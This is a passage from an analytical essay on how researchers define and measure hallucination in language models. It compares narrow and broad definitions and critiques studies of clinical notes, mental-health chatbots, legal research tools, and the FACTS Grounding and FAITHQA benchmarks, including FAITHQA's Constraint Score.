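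| A lucky guess that is true but has no basis in the prompt or training data | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Announcing the *Encanto* sequel | Depends on whether the retrieved pages or the real world prevail | Hallucination | Not a hallucination, if the summary matches the retrieved pages |

They differ most clearly over lucky guesses. Bang and colleagues care where a claim came from, while Liu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues care whether it is right. The origin of a claim matters to a developer because the next guess may be wrong, but a user usually wants to know whether the claim is right.

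### How researchers define the word

Kim and colleagues also examined how 91 papers about text define hallucination. All had "hallucination" in the title and were published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Hallucination meant a confident or plausible error in 35% of them, any factual error regardless of confidence in 40%, output unfaithful to a source in 21%, and output that contradicts itself in 4%.

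None of these four categories covers unmet requests, so the audit cannot show how many papers use the broad definition. It does suggest that most of the field does not restrict the term to confident errors. The categories are also coarse. Kim and colleagues list *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although its central argument is that hallucination and factual error differ.

They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them the new categories. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Nineteen thought it important to classify hallucinations by whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge or has it and misapplies it.

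The sample was small, and everyone in it had published work using the term "hallucination". "Uncertainty" was also ambiguous, because it covered both doubt that a model expresses and methods that estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Even if all 23 took it to mean expressed doubt, their answers support only excluding replies such as "I don't know". Someone could agree with them and still want to count an essay that skips a requested topic as a hallucination.

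### Implied claims

To count only false claims, we need a way to decide what an output claims, which may include implied claims as well as literal ones. Suppose a user asks who won a prize and the model replies "Jon Fosse". The name is a claim only when we read it together with the question, so anyone who marks short answers is already counting implied claims.

If we read longer answers in the same way, several of the best examples for the broad definition contain false claims. Hao and colleagues, for example, quote a list of Spanish explorers that includes Magellan. A note that he was born in Portugal partly withdraws the implied claim that he was Spanish, but the list still falsely claims that he sailed all the way round the world.

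The model that summarised a missing article began with "Here is a summary of your article", which implies that the user had supplied one. Liu and colleagues allow the reference world to include the conversation, so this claim counts as false even if every sentence after it is true.

Many of the queries in Hao and colleagues' benchmark invite failures of this kind. Of its 20,068 queries, 15,068 leave out a text that the task requires, and if a model answers anyway, its response will often imply that the text was there. Another 3,000 ask for lists of people or things that meet several conditions, where a wrong entry falsely implies that the person or thing meets them all. The other 2,000 ask for stories and poems, and a poem with the wrong number of words in a line contains no claim about its length. A narrow definition that includes implied claims could therefore cover many of the failures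 that Hao and colleagues present as going beyond facts.

Liu and colleagues do not say clearly whether implied claims count. Their formal definition covers claims "expressed" in the output, but elsewhere they refer to claims that the output implies. Counting implied claims without some limit would erase the difference between the narrow and broad definitions. Every answer arguably implies "this is what you asked for", and if that counts as a claim, every answer that fails the request contains a false claim.

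The narrow definition can reasonably cover statements about the output itself and whatever the reader has to assume for the answer to make sense as a reply, but no further. "Here are ten examples" is then a false claim if only nine follow, but nine examples with no introduction are just an incomplete list. An essay that silently skips one of three requested topics makes no false claim either, nor does an English reply to someone who wanted Spanish. These failures fall outside the definition unless the output also includes a false statement that it meets the request.

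### True but misleading statements

A supporter of the broad definition can reply that omissions mislead people too. Someone who reads only that TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion may assume that the quarter went as expected. Willison raised a similar concern in February 2025 about OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. He wrote that users can catch most of its hallucinations by checking the references, but cannot easily spot "misinformation by omission", where the tool's searches missed a crucial detail. His concern is a reason to take omissions seriously, but he discussed them separately from hallucinations.

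Ehud Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, suggests a definition that would cover some of these cases. He thinks any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. One of his examples is a basketball report that says Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but he played for the other team.

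This proposal is wider than a rule that counts only literally false statements, but much narrower than the broad definition. It would include the sentence about Thomas, the entry for Magellan, and, if readers took the missing bad news to mean there was none, the one-line TechCorp summary. It would exclude the English reply and the badly formed poem because they mislead nobody.

Different readers may draw different conclusions from the same words. Reiter describes a sentence in which the Milwaukee Bucks' "frontcourt" had done most of the damage. Readers disagreed about whether this was a hallucination, because some took the frontcourt to mean three players and others only two. He also asks whether it is a hallucination to describe a tourist attraction as "close" when it is 10 kilometres away. Omissions are also a problem, because a missing fact misleads only readers who would have expected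 to see it.

Reiter also objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no matter. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may receive the wrong care. The same mistake about the patient's wife would probably do no harm. If one false claim is enough to make a summary a hallucination, both summaries qualify, and the label doesn't show which is worse. A summary that doesn't mention that the patient really was vomiting could be just as dangerous, but the same rule would not count it as a hallucination if everything in it is true.

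## The case for measuring each failure separately

A clinic choosing software to summarise consultations needs to know how often the software invents symptoms and how often it leaves them out. Separate measures are appealing because the clinic can count both failures without deciding whether a missing symptom is a hallucination. More researchers use separate measures than argue for them, so the case rests largely on studies in which separate counts showed something a single count would have hidden.

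### Hallucination and omission as opposites

The neatest version comes from work on programs that turn structured data into sentences. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) discusses a scheme that Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner proposed in 2020. It depends on whether one statement follows from another, meaning that the first must be true whenever the second is. An output contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and it contains an omission if the input does not follow from the output. With the symbol ⊨ for "the right side follows from the left", a good output has to pass two tests:

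No hallucination: input ⊨ output

No omission: output ⊨ input

Suppose the input describes a place, x, as a restaurant with Italian food and low prices. "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" passes both tests. "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" contains a hallucination, because the input could be true of a restaurant that serves meat. "x is an Italian restaurant" contains an omission, because that sentence could be true of an expensive restaurant.

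Van Deemter objects that the scheme treats some very different errors alike. "x is a veggie restaurant" and "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" both fail both tests, but the first might be true of the restaurant, while the second contradicts the data. The older division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations separates those two, but it ignores omissions, so it puts "x is a veggie restaurant" in the same class as "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant". He therefore combines the two schemes.

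| Output | Follows from the input? | Does the input follow from it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" | Yes | Yes | Well matched |
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Yes | No | Too weak |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | No | Yes | Too strong |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | No | No | Independent of the input |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | No | No | Contradicts the input |

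He adds categories for outputs that are true regardless of the data ("x is Italian or not") and for outputs that contradict themselves ("x is a veggie steak restaurant").

Van Deemter acknowledges that even the combined scheme has limits. It shows whether information is missing but not how much. "The cat is on the mat" gets the same label as "x is a veggie restaurant", since both are logically independent of the input. The tests also need a checker that understands ordinary language. One that interprets words literally would mark "wall-to-wall sunshine" as a hallucination because there are no walls in the weather data, and it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees.

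The omission test works only when the task is to express everything in the input, which is a bigger problem for assistants. Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so only the hallucination test carries over to them unchanged. For open questions, which supply no content to express, van Deemter suggests asking whether the output is true and whether it is informative enough for its purpose, though he doubts that anyone can always answer either question objectively.

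Whether an answer is informative enough depends on what the user wanted. If someone asks only what kind of food x serves, "x is an Italian restaurant" leaves out nothing that matters. Counting omissions therefore requires interpreting the user's request, as the broad definition does. Neither test was designed to catch a poem with the wrong number of words in a line, so an evaluator who wants to cover every unmet request needs at least a third count.

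### Clinical notes

In medicine, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) applied something close to the two tests by hand in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, mostly to test different prompts and workflows for GPT-4 on transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked each note. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and marked an omission if the note left out a clinically relevant sentence from the transcript. Either error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

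| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that omissions were more common but that hallucinations were more likely to cause harm. That is right for a single error picked at random, but the two percentages have different denominators, which makes the difference in frequency look smaller than it was. There were about nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, and more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A hospital that tracked only hallucinations would have missed about three-quarters of the errors that could have affected a patient's care. The omission count may be somewhat inflated, however, because a single missing fact may take up several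 sentences of conversation.

The separate counts also helped the researchers choose between designs. In one experiment, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before it wrote the note. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an earlier structured prompt. In another experiment, a change to the writing instructions led to fewer omissions than the baseline but a few more hallucinations, mostly minor.

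Over 25 notes, one of the two best designs produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. The difference of one hallucination could easily be chance, but ten fewer major omissions is a good reason to prefer the second design. Someone who looked only at hallucinations would have had a weak reason to choose the first. Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, and these had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's notes.

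These results come from an old model, a 2023 version of GPT-4. The totals combine results from good and bad prompts, so they are not the error rates of any one system. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their baseline prompts came from its product.

Separate counts do not always reveal a trade-off. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) compares a system of several model-based agents working on a stroke case with a model working alone. The multiagent system had lower rates of both hallucination (20.6% against 33.6%) and omission (24.5% against 38.5%), so a combined score would also have favoured it.

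### Mental-health chatbots

A chatbot's reply has no transcript to check it against, so somebody has to decide what a good reply would have contained. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) had clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers make that judgment. Three annotators from different groups had to agree on each label, and a senior expert decided when they did not. The researchers found 87 hallucinations in 4,418 replies (1.97%) and 124 omissions in a set of 3,368 (3.68%).

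They illustrate hallucination with a reply that recommends a nonexistent drug, "Anxiolyze-500", for anxiety. Their example of omission is more troubling. A user mentions thoughts of self-harm and asks what to do, and the chatbot suggests talking to a trusted friend or family member but does not mention a crisis line, emergency services or professional help.

The reply about self-harm contains nothing false, and it answers the question. The user did not ask for a phone number, so whether omitting one fails the request depends on how broadly we read "What should I do?" An advantage of counting omissions separately is that we can record the failure without settling how to read the request.

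Labeling the two errors separately also showed that automatic checkers fail differently on each. When Hussain and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, it caught only 9% of the hallucinations but 67% of the omissions. Only 54% of the replies it flagged for omissions had one, which is little better than guessing if half the test replies had omissions, as the figures imply. The newer GPT-5 caught 15% of hallucinations and 72% of omissions, and about three-quarters of its omission flags were wrong. A single accuracy figure for either judge would have hidden that it missed most hallucinations and flagged omissions that weren't there.

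Hussain and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each error, using features such as signs of an invented name or an unprofessional tone. Both errors were still hard to detect reliably. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching errors and avoiding false alarms, their best results on their own data were about 0.7 for hallucinations and 0.64 for omissions. Individual people averaged 0.54, even after the researchers excluded those who scored below 0.2.

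### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research software had a commercial reason to define hallucination carefully, but they defined it differently. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes or regulations. Another defined hallucinations as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false".

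Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination-Free?* that the LexisNexis claim could be true only in the very narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. By that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query would be free of hallucinations. When they asked Lexis+ AI, the company's assistant, for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided.

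To test such products, Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal queries. They wrote or adapted 162 of them and copied the other 40 from an existing legal benchmark and a set of bar exam practice questions. They registered the queries publicly before running the study, so that nobody could suspect them of choosing questions to suit the results. They judged whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether its citations supported it. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

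- "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is accurate.
- "Yes" with no citation is incomplete, because a lawyer needs the authority. A refusal or an irrelevant answer is also incomplete.
- "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination, because it falsely claims that the case supports the answer.
- "No" is a hallucination because it is false.

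The results for the three commercial tools were:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often. Ask Practical Law AI could draw only on articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often couldn't answer the question. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would have thought the two tools equally good. Excluding incomplete answers, nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's.

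Counting refusals and false answers together would hide how differently they affect a lawyer. A lawyer can see that a tool has declined to answer and look elsewhere, but may rely on a false account of a case. Westlaw's tool, for instance, sometimes stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held.

The study's categories miss some incomplete answers. Magesh and colleagues coded an answer as correct if it was true and relevant, even if it did not fully address the question. An answer that covered one of two legal issues, with good citations, could therefore count as accurate. "Incomplete" in this study mostly means a missing answer or a missing citation, whereas an omission in the clinical study means a missing fact. The labels were fairly consistent. A fourth person who relabelled 48 answers from the written instructions agreed with the original label 85% of the time. The tests date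 from spring 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a newer version, so the percentages are out of date.

### Answers based on documents

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, checks for unmet requests separately. Each prompt contains a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model has to write a long answer based on the document (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). Other models first disqualify any answer that does not fulfil the request, then judge whether the document fully supports each remaining answer.

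According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark has 1,719 examples, 859 of them private, and it originally used three judge models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A later version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the prompts and updates the judges. The tasks are summarizing, rewriting documents and answering questions, and they exclude creative writing, mathematics and anything that needs expert knowledge.

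Without the first step, a model asked to compare three products could copy one sentence from the document and receive full marks for support. But the final score merges the two steps, so two models with the same score may have failed for different reasons, one by ignoring requests and the other by making things up. The final score penalises roughly the same outputs as the broad definition of "hallucination", though it is called "factuality".

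*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) argues against merging failures in this way. Scientists judged a model's answers to questions about their own papers. One question was how a team had tested an array of microphones before deploying it. The answer was accurate but left out the main test, which had taught the team most of what it learned about improving the array.

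They sort answers into four groups by whether each is correct and whether it is complete. They think combining the groups would hide different kinds of failure that call for different responses. An answer can also be both incorrect and incomplete. The three labels in the legal study can't show this, because the study labels an answer with a false statement only as a hallucination.

Asking about each error separately may help people notice it. When ten scientists commented freely on the answers, eight noticed that an answer had missed the main point of a paper, but only one noticed invented details in a citation. Many more noticed invented details when they went through a list of specific questions. They used the list second, though, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading the answers.

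### Severity

Two separate counts can still mislead if every error has the same weight. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter argues that a system with more hallucinations may be better if fewer of them do damage. He cites researchers who grade errors by their consequences. Some in medicine distinguish critical from non-critical errors, and others in tourism rate the business impact of errors as low, medium or high.

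The same reasoning applies when comparing the two kinds of failure. Imagine a second chatbot that tells the user with thoughts of self-harm to call a crisis line and gives the right number, but gets the year the line opened and the location of its head office wrong. Its reply contains two false claims and the original reply had none, but the second chatbot's reply is much safer. Van Deemter gives a similar case of a weather forecast that doesn't mention an approaching hurricane, which leads listeners to think none is coming. A forecast that mentioned the hurricane but got several temperatures slightly wrong would serve them better.

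One way to include severity is to count each major error as w minor ones. For the clinical notes, the totals would be:

Hallucinations: 107 + 84w

Omissions: 1,426 + 286w

If a major error counts as much as ten minor ones, hallucinations score 947 and omissions 4,286. No other weight would reverse the order, because there were more omissions than hallucinations among both major and minor errors. The order could change only if a major hallucination did several times as much harm as a major omission, and we can't tell whether it did because the study graded errors only as major or minor.

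Asgari and colleagues also used a finer scale, adapted from safety assessments of medical devices. It combines how likely an error is with how bad the result could be, from minor harm to catastrophe, and accounts for how many patients the error could affect. People using the scale had to judge hypothetical consequences, since nobody treated a patient on the basis of these notes.

### Comparing many scores

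A long list of scores is hard to use. If one product has fewer false claims and another has fewer omissions, the buyer still has to decide which failure matters more. The list can also grow quickly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues identified 20 error patterns in seven categories, which may help a developer find faults but would mean little on a product page.

Scores with the same name are not always comparable either. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Part of that range may come from studies using different units. Asgari and colleagues reported hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. If each of their 191 hallucinations was in a different note, 42% of notes would contain one. Every extra score needs its own unit, so separate measures create more opportunities for this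 confusion. The same review found only one study that had analysed the risk to patients, so most published rates come without any indication of severity.

An evaluation can publish one headline figure along with its parts, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* does for its set of benchmarks. It reports an average for comparing models and also gives the score on each task, on the grounds that separate analysis is more informative. But those parts are tasks, not types of failure. The legal study is a better example because its three percentages add up to 100, so a reader can see both "65% accurate" and how the other 35% divides.

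Many people will quote only the headline score, so its weights still matter. Each kind of failure counts equally in an average unless someone chooses other weights, and a hospital and a travel agency should probably choose different ones. Publishing the separate scores at least lets each of them recalculate the headline score with its own weights.

Each separate measure also needs a name, which is where the claim that names matter less is weakest. LexisNexis could have separately reported the share of its citations that linked to real documents. That figure might have been accurate and useful, but buyers would still have misunderstood it if the company had called it a hallucination rate. "Citations that link to a real document" would have been clearer, though less attractive in an advertisement.

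## Can unmet requests and false claims be labelled reliably?

Every score for unmet requests or false claims combines many judgments about whether an answer has a particular fault. If two careful labellers often disagree, the score depends on who did the labelling. Labellers can also agree but measure the wrong thing because they follow the same bad rule.

Annotators label a false claim by deciding what the answer claims and whether it is true. They can't label a request as unmet until they have decided what the user asked for, and users often leave part of that unsaid.

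### A benchmark for unmet requests

Hao and colleagues built the FAITHQA benchmark to measure intent hallucination, their term for an answer that omits or misinterprets part of a query. GPT-4 generated its 20,068 queries, a model checked whether each was answerable, and human experts then reviewed them.

The 5,000 omission queries contain everything the model needs, and they test whether its answer meets every condition. Of these, 3,000 ask for a list of people or things. Hao and colleagues took 3,000 concepts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and had a model write a question with several conditions about each. The other 2,000 queries ask for stories and poems, with conditions drawn at random from 40 that the researchers wrote by hand. A query is "easy" if it has up to four conditions and "hard" if it has more.

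The remaining 15,068 queries test how a model reacts to missing content. Each sets a task that needs three texts but supplies only two. In 3,210 of them, the model has to judge how well a response answers a question, given an article. In the other 11,858, it has to summarise three news articles or explain how they relate to each other. Ideally, the model points out what is missing and either asks for it or declines the task.

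On three-quarters of the benchmark, a model does best by not doing what the user asked. In FAITHQA, "you haven't attached the third article" is the right answer, although the broad definition, read literally, counts it as a hallucination. That choice is sensible, but it makes the labels depend on what a reasonable user would want as well as the query's wording.

### The Constraint Score

Hao and colleagues also devised a method for marking answers, called the Constraint Score. It runs from 0 to 10, and by default GPT-4o makes all the judgments. The steps are:

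1. Check that the query comes with all the material it needs. If something is missing, stop and ask for it.
2. Identify the subject, the action and the context of the request.
3. List the constraints and sort them into three classes. Constraints on location, time, subject and action are mandatory. Those on quantity, and qualifiers, are important. Everything else is optional, including exclusions and requirements specific to a field.
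4. Decide whether the answer satisfies each constraint, yes or no.
5. Add up the weights of the satisfied constraints, divide by the total weight and multiply by 10.

As a formula:

Constraint Score = 10 × (weight of satisfied constraints ÷ weight of all constraints)

Hao and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, giving a mandatory constraint 3, an important one 2 and an optional one 1. They say the weights reflect importance and also offset how often each class occurs. But mandatory constraints are already the most common, with two to six in a typical query, so giving them the largest weight increases their dominance instead of offsetting their frequency.

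One FAITHQA query asks for three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. GPT-4o's list included Ferdinand Magellan, with a note that he came from Portugal. Here is one way to split the query, assuming that Magellan's birthplace is the only fault in the answer:

| Constraint | Class | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people are explorers | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
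| They are European | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| They sailed around the world | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| They did so before the 18th century | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| There are three of them | Important | 2 | Yes |
| None was born in England or Portugal | Optional | 1 | No |

The satisfied constraints account for 14 of the 15 points of weight, so the answer scores 9.3. Hao and colleagues say that a score of 9 or more indicates "strong adherence", 7 to 8 indicates partial satisfaction, and 7 or less suggests a major intent hallucination. Their example of an intent hallucination would therefore fall in the top band.

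The low weight for exclusions is hard to defend. If someone with a nut allergy asks for a cake recipe without nuts, that condition is not the least important part of the request. Yet a recipe for almond cake could satisfy every other constraint and score above 9.

The score also depends on how GPT-4o sorts the constraints. The condition about England and Portugal is an exclusion, but it is also about location, which would make it mandatory. A strict judge might also reject the claim that Magellan sailed around the world, since he died on the way. These two choices give four possible scores for the same answer:

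| | Birthplace is optional | Birthplace is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the birthplace fails** | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| **The voyage fails too** | 7.3 | 6.5 |

The top left cell is "strong adherence" and the bottom right is a major intent hallucination. The label can change from one to the other without anyone making a careless mistake.

Hao and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by also reporting how many answers are "perfect", meaning that they score 10. A perfect answer has to satisfy every constraint, so the weights don't affect this measure. All four versions of the Magellan answer would count as flawed. But the measure doesn't distinguish an answer that breaks one optional constraint from a useless one, and it still depends on which constraints GPT-4o extracted.

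### Requests with more than one reading

Extracting constraints is easy when a request is clear, but some of the examples that Hao and colleagues chose to illustrate their benchmark are unclear. One asks for a poem in which every line has exactly seven words, with "each word ending with a different vowel (A, E, I, O, U)". With only five vowels, no poem can meet this request as written, even though the queries went through two rounds of checking.

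An annotator could mark every poem as a failure or accept a looser reading of the request, such as that every word must end in some vowel. Both choices are reasonable, but they would produce different labels. A model that pointed out the contradiction would arguably have given the best answer, but the query is meant to test omission, and an ideal response to such a query satisfies every constraint.

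The query about Spanish explorers has a milder problem. Hao and colleagues extract the constraint "Particularly from Spain", which in ordinary English expresses a preference, but they mark an answer as flawed if it includes anyone who is not from Spain. "From Spain" could also mean either born there or sailing for the Spanish crown. The version about explorers "not born in England or Portugal" is a better test because it specifies birthplace.

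The rules for missing content are not entirely consistent either. According to the main description, a model should ideally detect the gap and either ask for the missing text or refuse. But when Hao and colleagues sorted failures by type, they counted a model as hallucinating only if it invented a third article, not if it merely failed to say that there were only two. They reasoned that a model in the second case was still following the prompt. A model that summarised the two articles it had without mentioning the missing third would therefore fall short of the ideal but not count as hallucinating.

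They also describe models that invent an article but say openly that it is hypothetical. This is less deceptive than passing it off as the user's article, and a user who forgot an attachment might find it helpful or irritating. Under the narrow definition, the response would contain no false claim about what the user supplied. Anyone labelling intent has to decide whether the user would have wanted the model to stop, and the query doesn't show this.

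Other constraints are easy to interpret but badly suited to a model judge. Hao and colleagues report that models often get the number of words in a line wrong, and they suspect this happens because models process text in chunks that don't match words or letters. GPT-4o, the judge, processes text the same way. A short program could count the words without error, so a better method would use programs for such constraints and the model for those that need interpretation.

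### Results for models from 2024

Hao and colleagues tested seven models on samples of about 150 queries for most combinations of task, topic and difficulty. The table gives the share of perfect answers for four of them.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 49% | 37% | 57% | 20% |
| Stories | 38% | 34% | 29% | 8% |
| Poems | 40% | 60% | 51% | 7% |
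| Judging a response, one text missing | 9% | 29% | 7% | 23% |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12% | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6% | 9% | 4% | 11% |

These models are all old now, so the figures are mainly useful for judging the method. When a text was missing, every model failed most of the time. The average scores make this much less obvious, because an answer about an article that doesn't exist can apparently still earn most of the marks. GPT-4o answered only 6% of the summary queries perfectly, yet its average Constraint Score on them was 7.6, in or near the range for partial satisfaction.

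It is unclear how the method produced those averages. Its first step is to stop if any material is missing, which should happen on every query of this type. Hao and colleagues do not explain how they extracted constraints after that. This gap matters because the invented summary is one of their two main examples of intent hallucination.

They also say that the perfect rate consistently declines as the number of constraints increases. For the list questions, they compare easy and hard queries for seven models on three topics. The rate fell in 16 of the 21 comparisons and rose in 5. Some of the rises were tiny, but Llama 3 70B went from 48% on easy questions about culture to 66% on hard ones, too large a difference to dismiss as chance with samples of this size.

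Even the declines might occur because models know less about the subjects of the hard questions. Hao and colleagues wrote simpler questions about well-known concepts and more complex questions about obscure ones. Stories are a fairer test because their constraints are drawn at random from the same list. GPT-4o's perfect rate on stories fell from 53% on easy queries to 22% on hard ones, but its average score fell only from 8.4 to 7.6. Much of the drop in the perfect rate may therefore have occurred simply because hard queries give a model more chances to fail. The pattern was weaker for poems, where Llama 3 70B got 51% on both easy and hard queries.

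Another of their measures has two incompatible descriptions. For the list questions, they ran a fact check on the flawed answers and reported a percentage for each model. In the results caption, they define it as the share of flawed answers that are factually accurate. In the text, they say that larger models have lower percentages and that fact-checking is therefore less able to catch their failures. That conclusion follows only if the percentage is the share that the fact check caught.

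According to the caption, the share of flawed answers that passed the fact check, averaged over topics and difficulties, was about 47% for GPT-4o and 74% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The text instead describes these percentages as the share that failed. The finding that most models' flawed answers usually pass a fact check, an important part of the case for the broad definition, depends on the caption being correct.

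GPT-4o checks each answer for factual errors and for factual information that the query required but the answer omits. It does this five times and takes the most consistent result, and a second system then checks any problems against Wikipedia. Because the procedure also looks for omissions, it can flag an answer in which every statement is true. The description of the procedure doesn't settle how to read the percentages, but on any reading they don't cleanly separate false claims from unmet requests.

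### Comparing the score with human judgment

To validate the Constraint Score, Hao and colleagues had five paid students mark 1,000 answers, half to questions that asked for a list and half to requests for stories and poems. They compared the students' marks with the Constraint Score and with a baseline in which GPT-4o gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 10.

The Constraint Score matched the students' marks much more closely than the baseline did. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the two sets of marks, was 0.50, compared with 4.72 for the baseline. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points on the ten-point scale.

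However, the students were also calculating Constraint Scores. The page where they entered their marks took them through the same steps, from checking for missing material to sorting constraints as mandatory, important or optional. They too had to treat exclusions as optional. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o could apply the scheme much as the students did, but not that the scheme agrees with what users care about. The baseline was at a disadvantage because its marks did not come from the formula the students were using.

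Hao and colleagues conclude that the baseline is biased, but their figures suggest that bias was a small part of its error. It scored answers 0.73 points lower on average than the students did. The square of that is 0.53, about a ninth of the baseline's mean squared error of 4.72. The rest was scatter in both directions. The Constraint Score was 0.47 points too high on average, which accounts for nearly half of its much smaller error.

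The paper combines the students' judgments by majority vote but does not report how often the students agreed before voting. Without that figure, we can't tell whether they extracted similar constraints from the same query or disagreed about many of them. None of the 1,000 answers came from the missing-content tasks, which make up three-quarters of the benchmark, so this comparison provides no evidence about those tasks.

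Hao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 as the judge on 500 examples and got a very similar comparison of models, with a correlation of 0.93. They report that GPT-4o is about 98% accurate at deciding whether an answer satisfies a constraint, and Claude 3.5 about 97%, but they don't explain how they established the correct decisions. These results make it less likely that GPT-4o favours its own answers. But both judges received the same instructions about what counts as a constraint, so they could make the same mistakes.

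### Two rules for labelling false claims

Labelling false claims might seem easier, because a labeller can look up the facts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with short reference answers. Researchers who develop hallucination detectors often have a model answer such questions, then use an automatic method to compare each answer with the reference and label it as hallucinated or not.

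The comparison can follow either of two rules. Let R be the reference answer, and let ⊨ again mean that the right side follows from the left:

Support rule: the answer is a hallucination if, for some claim c in it, R ⊨ c does not hold.

Correctness rule: the answer is a hallucination if, for some claim c in it, R ⊨ not-c, or c is specific, checkable and false.

The support rule and the correctness rule usually give the same result. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" passes both rules, and "Lyon" fails both. "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails both, because the date is false even though the name is correct. The results differ when an answer adds something true that the reference doesn't support. One question in the study is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model answered that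 it flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. This answer passes the correctness rule because it is true, but it fails the support rule because the reference doesn't mention Victoria.

This is the same problem as the "2016" in the summary about Zac Goldsmith, but the stricter rule is harder to defend here. Although a news article is meant to contain the material for a summary, a one-word answer to a trivia question was never meant to list everything true that someone might say in reply.

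Valjakka and colleagues had three small open models each answer the same 300 questions, drawn from three existing sets. One person labelled all 900 answers by the correctness rule, starting from the reference answer. When that wasn't enough, the labeller could consult Wikipedia, search the web or use AI tools for support. This person judged that 401 of the answers contained a hallucination.

A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271 (90%). Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.88. It was lower (0.69) on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but the sample for each set of questions was small.

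That is strong agreement by the usual standards for this sort of work, but the conditions were favourable. The questions mostly had definite answers, and the instructions settled many difficult cases in advance. For instance, "I am not sure" never counted as a hallucination, and a vague answer counted only if it contradicted the reference or included a specific false detail.

### The effect of changing the rule

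Valjakka and colleagues then had seven models label the same 900 answers. Under one prompt, the models had to mark any claim that the reference did not support, without using outside knowledge. Under another, they had to mark claims that were contradicted or false, and the prompt specified that a claim was not contradicted just because it was missing from the reference.

In the table, kappa measures agreement with the first human labeller, averaged over the three models that wrote the answers. A false alarm is an answer that only the judge marked as a hallucination, and a miss is one that only the human marked. The arrows show the change from the support rule to the correctness rule.

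| Judge | Kappa | False alarms (out of 499) | Misses (out of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 → 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
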